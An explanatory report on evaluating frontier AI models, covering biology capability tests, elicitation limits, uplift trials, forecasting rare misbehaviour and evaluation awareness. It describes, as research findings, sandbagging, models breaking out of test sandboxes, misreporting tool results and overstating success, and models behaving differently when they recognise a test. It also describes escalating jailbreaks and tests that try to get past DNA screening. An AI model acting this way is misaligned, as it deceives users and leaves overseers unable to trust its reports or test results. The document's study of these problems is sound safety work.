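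The specialist would need to design biological sequences that nobody has made before, a skill that many routes to a weapon require. Anthropic tested this skill with a puzzle from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment, but is not told what the experiment measured. It must predict the numbers for other sequences, then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Dyno has not published the data, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

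Dyno had already given the puzzle to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model got two hours of tool use, a graphics chip, standard scientific software and up to a million tokens, and made eight attempts. Anthropic ran its biological tests on several versions saved during training, and on one without the safeguards that make Claude refuse harmful requests. It reports the highest score on each test as an estimate of the most the model can do.

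The puzzle produces two scores: the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the true values, and the true value of the model's best design. Anthropic set two levels of concern: an average score that beats three-quarters of the people, and one that beats the best person. Opus 5 passed the first level on both scores. One of its eight attempts also beat the best person at predicting the values of the top sequences.

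Opus 5 also passed a second CB-2 test, on predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Across the automated tests, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model overall, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was below the threshold.

Anthropic treats both tests as early indicators of an ability that is necessary but not sufficient, so the scores were not conclusive. A small experiment provided more important evidence. It gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project on its own. The model had to produce 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 did not finish the job in either of its two runs. In one, it stopped trying to distinguish the two targets and delivered 17 unranked designs. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 tended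 to lose hours on elaborate checks of its own work.

The project resembles real research much more than a two-hour puzzle does, but three runs are little evidence for such a decision. The argument also depends on Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. Anthropic ran no tests with human participants on Opus 5 because it did not consider the model an advance on Mythos 5.

Later decisions have rested on similar reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) places the model below CB-2 partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi agreed in November that the next model was also below the threshold, but complained that Anthropic does not make clear what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, outsiders can't check the decision,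 and forecasters have no fixed point to extend a trend to.

### What a failed test leaves open

If a model completes a well-made task without cheating, it can do that task. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too soon.

A model can fail a small number of attempts at a task by chance. If it fails all eight of eight independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

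Weak elicitation also leaves doubt about a test result, and giving the model more attempts can't remove it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their methods would reveal that ability 60% of the time. If the model doesn't show the ability in the test, the chance that it has it is still about 15%. With methods that would reveal it 95% of the time, the same result would lower the chance to about 2%. How reassuring the result is therefore depends on how good the elicitation was, which evaluators rarely know. Anthropic calls eliciting a model's full scientific usefulness "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers.

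A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Bengio and colleagues note that experiments have produced this behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and look for sandbagging or refusals. The check works best if a model that holds back sometimes says so in its written reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi doubts that developers can rely on this for long.

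Further training is a stronger check. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough. But such demonstrations are difficult to write for a task that no person can do well.

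#### How much elicitation can add

Several experiments have measured how much a model's performance improves with better elicitation and no further training. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo fixed 2.7% of a set of real software faults when it received relevant files and wrote its answer in one go. It fixed 11% when it could use an ordinary command line, and 18% when it had special commands for searching, editing and testing the code, so the design of the tools mattered as well as having them.

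Using more computing power when a model answers can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had an open model try to fix a set of software faults. It solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The second figure counts a fault as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it is relevant to someone who can tell which attempt worked. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a person following a biological design may have no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

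Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared many such methods in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to match the gain from each method. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

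These figures come from older models, and today's products already include many of the methods. But newer models still benefit, as the UK AI Security Institute saw when it lifted the text limit in its cyber tests.

Users keep finding better tools and methods after a release, so a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can repeat the tests and add safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

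### How large a safety margin?

Developers can allow for later improvement by acting before tests show that a model has reached the dangerous level. The size of this *safety margin* depends on how fast the ability grows and how often they test. An ability that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> between tests *t* months apart. If it doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of the time horizons, and developers test every six months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, between tests.

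Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The table shows how early a developer would have to act.

| What the margin has to cover | Growth to allow for | Act when a test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Six months until the next test | 2.8-fold | 14 hours |
| Also two months to put safeguards in place | 4-fold | 10 hours |
| Also a doubling through better elicitation | 8-fold | 5 hours |

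If the ability doubled every three months instead, the last figure would be about three hours. The margin is therefore only as reliable as the growth forecast it is based on, and estimates of doubling times have changed substantially within months.

A wide margin also has a drawback: it applies precautions to models that are not yet dangerous. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just over five hours in November 2025, so a developer following the last row would have acted at about that point. About nine months later, METR estimated the horizon of leading models at around 40 hours. The wide margin would have been about right in this case, but the developer could not have known that in 2025.

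Developers can narrow the margin by testing more often. Anthropic generally tests several versions of a model during training and considers the trend between them as well as the final result. However, this arithmetic only works for measures that can meaningfully double, such as time horizons. A score of 60% on an exam can't double, and a rise from 60% to 70% doesn't translate into months of warning.

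### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use *evaluation gap* for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in the real world. One cause is that benchmarks become *saturated*, meaning that leading models all score near the top, or all far above the level that was supposed to signal concern. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic sets that level at the experts' average score of 22%. By July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 had scored 45%, Opus 4.8 47%, Mythos 5 56% and Opus 5 59%. Since all four are far above 22%, crossing that level no longer shows which of them would be more useful to an attacker.

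Some tasks are also faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, was for years one of the most quoted measures of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed (covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set, so a model that repaired everything correctly might score only 84%. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. Because these flaws can push scores either way, a difference of a few points between two models near the top means very little.

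Developers try to prevent such leaks by keeping test questions secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on dozens of models, publishes every result but not the questions. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the questions for faults.

Seemingly minor choices in test design also affect results. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a November 2026 post in which Anthropic warned that scores can change with the order of the answer options, or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. Anthropic also pointed out that people often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. A model that handles the first message well may provide it by the fifth, so a test with one question per conversation would miss the problem.

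Even a sound test may not resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. In one of Anthropic's biological tests, a model tries to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Opus 5 succeeded against at least one screening method for 7 of 10 target pathogens, but Anthropic is not confident that a better score on this test means more success against real screening.

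Making tests safer can make them less realistic. After models broke out of test environments in 2026, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave a model internet access, according to Ryan. A real attacker would have that access. Newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

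Finally, testers can only try what they have thought of. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider methods for anticipating misuse immature and report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### Automated tests, experts and trials

Evaluators can also involve people in testing, which costs more but provides different information. In *red-teaming*, people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for weaknesses or dangerous uses. In a *human uplift trial*, some participants attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without the model.

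| Method | Cost and speed | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Cheap to repeat, often within days | What a model can do alone on fixed tasks, and how it compares with others | Whether a person could make use of the ability |
| Expert red-teaming | Scarce specialists for days or weeks | Unexpected failures, and whether an expert finds the help useful | How much the expert would have achieved anyway |
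| Human uplift trials | Often months and many participants | How much the model adds to what people can already do | Small or rare effects, and models released after the trial |

Red-teamers can adapt when a model does something surprising, which a fixed test can't. But their results depend heavily on who takes part, what instructions they have, and how many rounds and tools they get. Bengio and colleagues warn that a team's failure to find a danger doesn't show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or time.

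In an expert exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, participants used the model to work on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. According to system card passages that Zvi quotes, graders estimated that the resulting reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

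These are estimates of what would have happened without the model, because the quoted results include no comparison group. But the experts also found that the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were, which no score would have shown. No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

An uplift trial makes the comparison directly, but few developers have run one. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed only one of seven companies, Anthropic, as having reported a trial on biological weapons. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

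Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result of such a trial as a ratio, *U*, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means no uplift. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to distinguish a person who works well with the model from one who just passes on its answer.

Their review of published trials shows how unstable these ratios are. Anthropic's first trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on drafting a plan gave a *U* of 2.1, which was statistically significant. In a later trial on the same kind of task, the model got 1.5, which was not significant, and Claude Opus 4 got 2.5. Since the figure for one unchanged model moved by 0.6, a gap of similar size between two models is hard to interpret.

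Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people designing safety trials should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. They propose trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and give a *U* of 5 as an example. If 5% of people succeed at a task without AI and 25% succeed with it, the trial needs about 80 people in each group, by the standard formula. By this standard, the large biology trial by Hong and colleagues was useful despite its unclear result. The top of its margin of error was 2.62, so it ruled out a fivefold improvement for the beginners, tasks and models it tested.

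The ratio is least reliable where people almost never succeed alone. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, *U* becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made the task newly possible. But if 5% of people can do the task unaided, a group of ten will contain no successes about 60% of the time, so an infinite *U* from a small trial may be due to chance.

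### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A trial that takes months may finish after the developer has replaced the model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting uplift in a new model from its benchmark scores, with a regression of the form

*U* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*BM*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*BM*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>*n*</sub>*BM*<sub>*n*</sub>

Each *BM* is a benchmark score, and each *β* is how much uplift (*U*) changes when that score rises by one unit. Researchers would estimate the *β* values from models that have already been through human trials. Suppose *U* had risen by 0.3 with a ten-point rise on a virology exam. A new model that scored 20 points higher than one with a *U* of 2 would then have a predicted *U* of 2.6. If the developer had set a limit of 2.5, it would run a new human trial. If the prediction were below the limit, the developer would rely on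 it and on occasional spot checks. Biology and computer intrusion would need separate equations because they require different skills.

The proposal is a sensible way to decide which models need a trial, but the data to fit it don't exist yet. Each data point requires a model with both a full set of benchmark scores and an uplift trial, and the trials are comparable only if they use the same task, similar participants and the same tools. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists nine evaluations with differing tasks and measures. Four give no sample size, and only one has public data. No evaluation reports a ratio for more than three models. Three data points are too few to test even an equation with three coefficients, because such an equation can generally fit them perfectly whether or not it can predict new results.

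A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten data points per coefficient. An equation with five benchmarks would therefore need trials of 50 models. At 80 people per model, that is over 4,000 participants, even if all the trials shared one comparison group. An equation with a single well-chosen benchmark would need trials of only ten models, which is expensive but possible for companies and governments working together.

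The participants' tasks are also stand-ins for the harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a stand-in if it explains more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. Up to three-quarters of the variation could then be unexplained, even before anyone extended the result to a real weapon. Errors in the stand-in would therefore add to errors in the regression.

Opus 5 shows how such a forecast could go wrong. A regression on Anthropic's automated biology tests would have predicted about as much uplift from Opus 5 as from Mythos 5, or slightly more, but only Mythos 5 finished the design project. If the ability to keep a long project on course affects uplift, the regression needs to include a benchmark that measures that ability.

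### Why developers say they "cannot rule out" a danger

A test that is easier than causing the real harm can give evidence that a model is safe, but it can't show that the model is dangerous. A model that can't answer exam questions about viruses probably can't guide someone through making one, but a model that answers them well may still be unable to. As models have passed these easier tests, developers have lost this evidence of safety.

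Tests sometimes cannot rule out that a model is dangerous. Anthropic reached roughly this conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons in May 2025, according to its *System card* (2025), and released the model with stronger safeguards. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it treats Opus 5 as if it can. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google, in the safety summary for its latest large model, also could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

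The doubt is easier to resolve in computer security, because a model can attack real software on an isolated network without hurting anyone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the most serious level in its safety policy. A model at this level can do at least one of two things without human guidance: find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access".

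There is no such direct demonstration in biology, so the uncertainty there can last through several generations of models. Developers also have less reason to resolve it once they have decided to apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic writes that establishing exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less consequential" when the necessary protections are already in place. That is reasonable for the company's own decision, but a government would still not know how large the danger is or whether it is growing.

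Precautions against an unproven danger also restrict legitimate users. According to Help Net Security, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, block most biology research tasks, though institutions can apply for fuller access.

A developer can truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability whether it puts the chance at 2% or 60%. If developers published that probability, and the test results that would raise or lower it, others could compare their estimates and check later whose was more accurate.

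## Can misbehaviour after release be predicted beforehand?

A developer that knows what a model can do still has to estimate how often the model will misbehave. A model that can deceive its users might do so in one conversation in ten or one in ten million.

### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that testers see no misbehaviour in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1,000 tests and a *p* of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. So after 1,000 clean tests, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the model misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of uses. If people use it 10 million times a day, it could still misbehave about 30,000 times a day.

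A handy approximation is that *n* clean tests put the failure rate below 3/*n*:

| Clean tests, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Every answer also has to be judged, and at this scale the judge will usually be another model. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms in 30 million tests, which would make a handful of real failures hard to find.

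The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Most safety tests aren't, because their designers write or select difficult cases. A model might fail 5% of those cases but almost never fail in ordinary use. It might also pass them all and then fail in a situation nobody thought to include.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Testers can learn more from each prompt if they measure how likely it is to make the model misbehave. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, so a single refusal doesn't show that the prompt is harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each prompt in a small sample, then use the highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger sample.

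Let *p* be the probability that a given prompt produces the behaviour. The method converts it into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. For many kinds of distribution, the share *S* of prompts that score above a high value of *ψ* follows

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

where *a* is negative. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. The score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds is then

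*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

and converting it back gives the probability, *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Two more tenfold increases would lower it to about 1.8, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should work about one time in 60, even though none of the 1,000 tested prompts worked more than one time in 10,000.

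Jones and colleagues tested whether misbehaviour could be predicted, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 questions about each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast how likely the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000 was to draw a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. However, the average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been far larger than that.

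Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. But a real harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated hundreds of answers per question from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the most effective question would work on more than half of the attempts.

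They also applied the method to misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might give a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, a model may behave differently as an agent than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

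A product can also be risky even if no single prompt is likely to cause misbehaviour. If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing misbehaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

The forecasts depend on the larger set of prompts resembling the sample. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but not the kind. They note that real attackers adapt to the model and that users try new things when a model improves. Their largest test covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample. A developer with 1,000 test prompts and a billion real ones would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

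### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI tries to get a representative sample by using conversations that people have already had with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method called Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
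2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Count each known kind of misbehaviour with a fixed grader, which is another model with set instructions. The count is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations. Some involve forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence. Others involve dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. One is *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something.

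The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

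OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts. A true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, and far more informative than the upper bound from a few thousand tests that find no misbehaviour.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. The simulation indicated that it would almost disappear, but it was three times as common as in GPT-5.2 and 21 times as common as forecast.

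#### Does it beat a simple guess?

A forecaster could also assume that every behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and it had no overall advantage (*p* = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which made the simple guess hard to beat. The rates of 11 behaviours rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer on eight of these. Developers most need to know about these changes, but they can't tell in advance which behaviours will change this much.

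The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused problems before. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in seven.

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but Williams and colleagues describe the timing more carefully. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The first set had no overall advantage over the simple guess either. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the method has been tested as a true forecast on only one model.

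The same grader produces both the forecast and the real rate. If it consistently misses a subtle kind of deception, both numbers will be too low and will still agree. Some graders read the model's chain of thought to judge whether it meant to deceive, so they would become less reliable if models stopped revealing their intentions there.

#### Where the errors come from

To find the cause of the forecasting errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation itself. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect its main cause was a mismatch between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which they have since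 fixed.

The other source of error is that people talk to the new model about different things. This error was smaller here, but these releases were similar products a few months apart. A new tool, a news event or the start of a school term can change what people ask. For a typical behaviour, rates also varied more from week to week within a single model's lifetime than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

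The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show a user gradually changing tactics in response to the new model, or a group of agents passing messages to one another. No one could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

#### Rare and unfamiliar failures

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. With 10 million messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would still appear 50 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

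Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. For example, if risky conversations make up 1% of real use but half of the sample, each failure in one of them should get a weight of one-fiftieth when estimating the failure rate in real use. Oversampling finds more failures for the same effort, but only if the developer knows which conversations are risky.

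The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common, so the test shows little about whether the search would catch subtler or rarer kinds. It seems the method could also have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, because the sycophancy affected ordinary conversations and was obvious within days.

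#### Agents and outside researchers

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that change over time. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the response to each command, using a copy of the original code and records of how real tools had responded.

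The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent. A model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulation had access to the code, the records and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 from its own sessions, they got misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

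Agents need their own forecasts, because misbehaviour seems more common among them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Transluce found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of real coding sessions. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed a task in about 0.26% of replies. A coding session contains many replies, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

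Outsiders without access to a company's private conversations can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. When comparing two models, the forecasts correctly picked the one that would misbehave less 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An outside group could make rough forecasts for several companies' models this way, though nobody knows whether old ChatGPT conversations are equally good for predicting the behaviour of another company's model.

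### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, puts that assumption in doubt.

Models recognise tests well. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The models also mistook too many real conversations for tests.

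Williams and colleagues did a similar check with GPT-5.2. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues, at least in ordinary chat.

Models also mention tests unprompted. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker recalled that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, the first time the speaker's team had seen this. On a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% of the time in real conversations.

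#### Worse behaviour in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's coding agents respond to warnings they come across during a long task, both in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the test, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

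Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real cases. In 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases, and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones, the models wrote that they were in a test.

The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they noticed the test. Overall, they respected the warning in 46.1% of test attempts. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. That fell to 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent to find. An agent that resists prompt injection should ignore planted instructions, so a model that made this mistake had a reason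 to ignore a genuine warning.

These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour, because harder cases might produce both wrong guesses and ignored warnings. To test this, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but their results improved substantially when they were told the correct aim and worsened substantially when they were told the wrong one.

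The test only roughly matched the real situations, and six models from one company are a small sample. OpenAI reported that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rates.

#### Better behaviour in the test

Other studies have found the pattern that people feared, in which models behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single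 task, but the difference between the two successive versions is large.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when researchers told them it was an alignment test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found a similar association without telling the models about a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it didn't. In one case, however, the model suspected a test, considered that refusing might be the right answer, and still carried out the hazardous instruction.

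These findings may be more consistent than they first appear. The cues in the Fable and war experiments revealed roughly what the researchers were measuring, so the models could work out what good behaviour would look like. Hsu and Arnesen also got better behaviour when they named the correct aim, whereas in their original test the models often guessed it wrong.

Training also affects which way the behaviour changes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot in ordinary conversation, but it would help when the instructions said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

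Some researchers have found that recognising a test has little effect on how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model that is very good at spotting tests may therefore behave no differently in them.

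A developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to every test score, because the effect can raise or lower scores. Even among Hsu and Arnesen's six models, the correction would vary widely. If a seventh model respected warnings in half of the test cases, the range they found would put its real rate between 60% and 87%. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test results and real use for its own models, but it can measure the gap for a new model only after people start using the model.

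#### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Most research on whether models know they are being tested counts how often they mention tests in what they write. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware. Asking the model afterwards doesn't show whether it knew during the test either, because it may realise only when asked.

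Researchers can study silent awareness of tests by deliberately building it into a model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that other researchers trained to add harmless labels to its code in tests but not in real use. If the labels appear and the model's reasoning never mentions a test, the model has probably recognised one silently. Researchers can use such a model to check whether a method for detecting awareness works, but the result may not carry over to ordinary models, which learn to recognise tests without special training.

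*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one commercial model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If so, some attempts labelled "unaware" are actually "aware", and comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than they look.

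### Combining tests, observation and auditors

In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways in which it measures alignment, each of which is weak where another is stronger.

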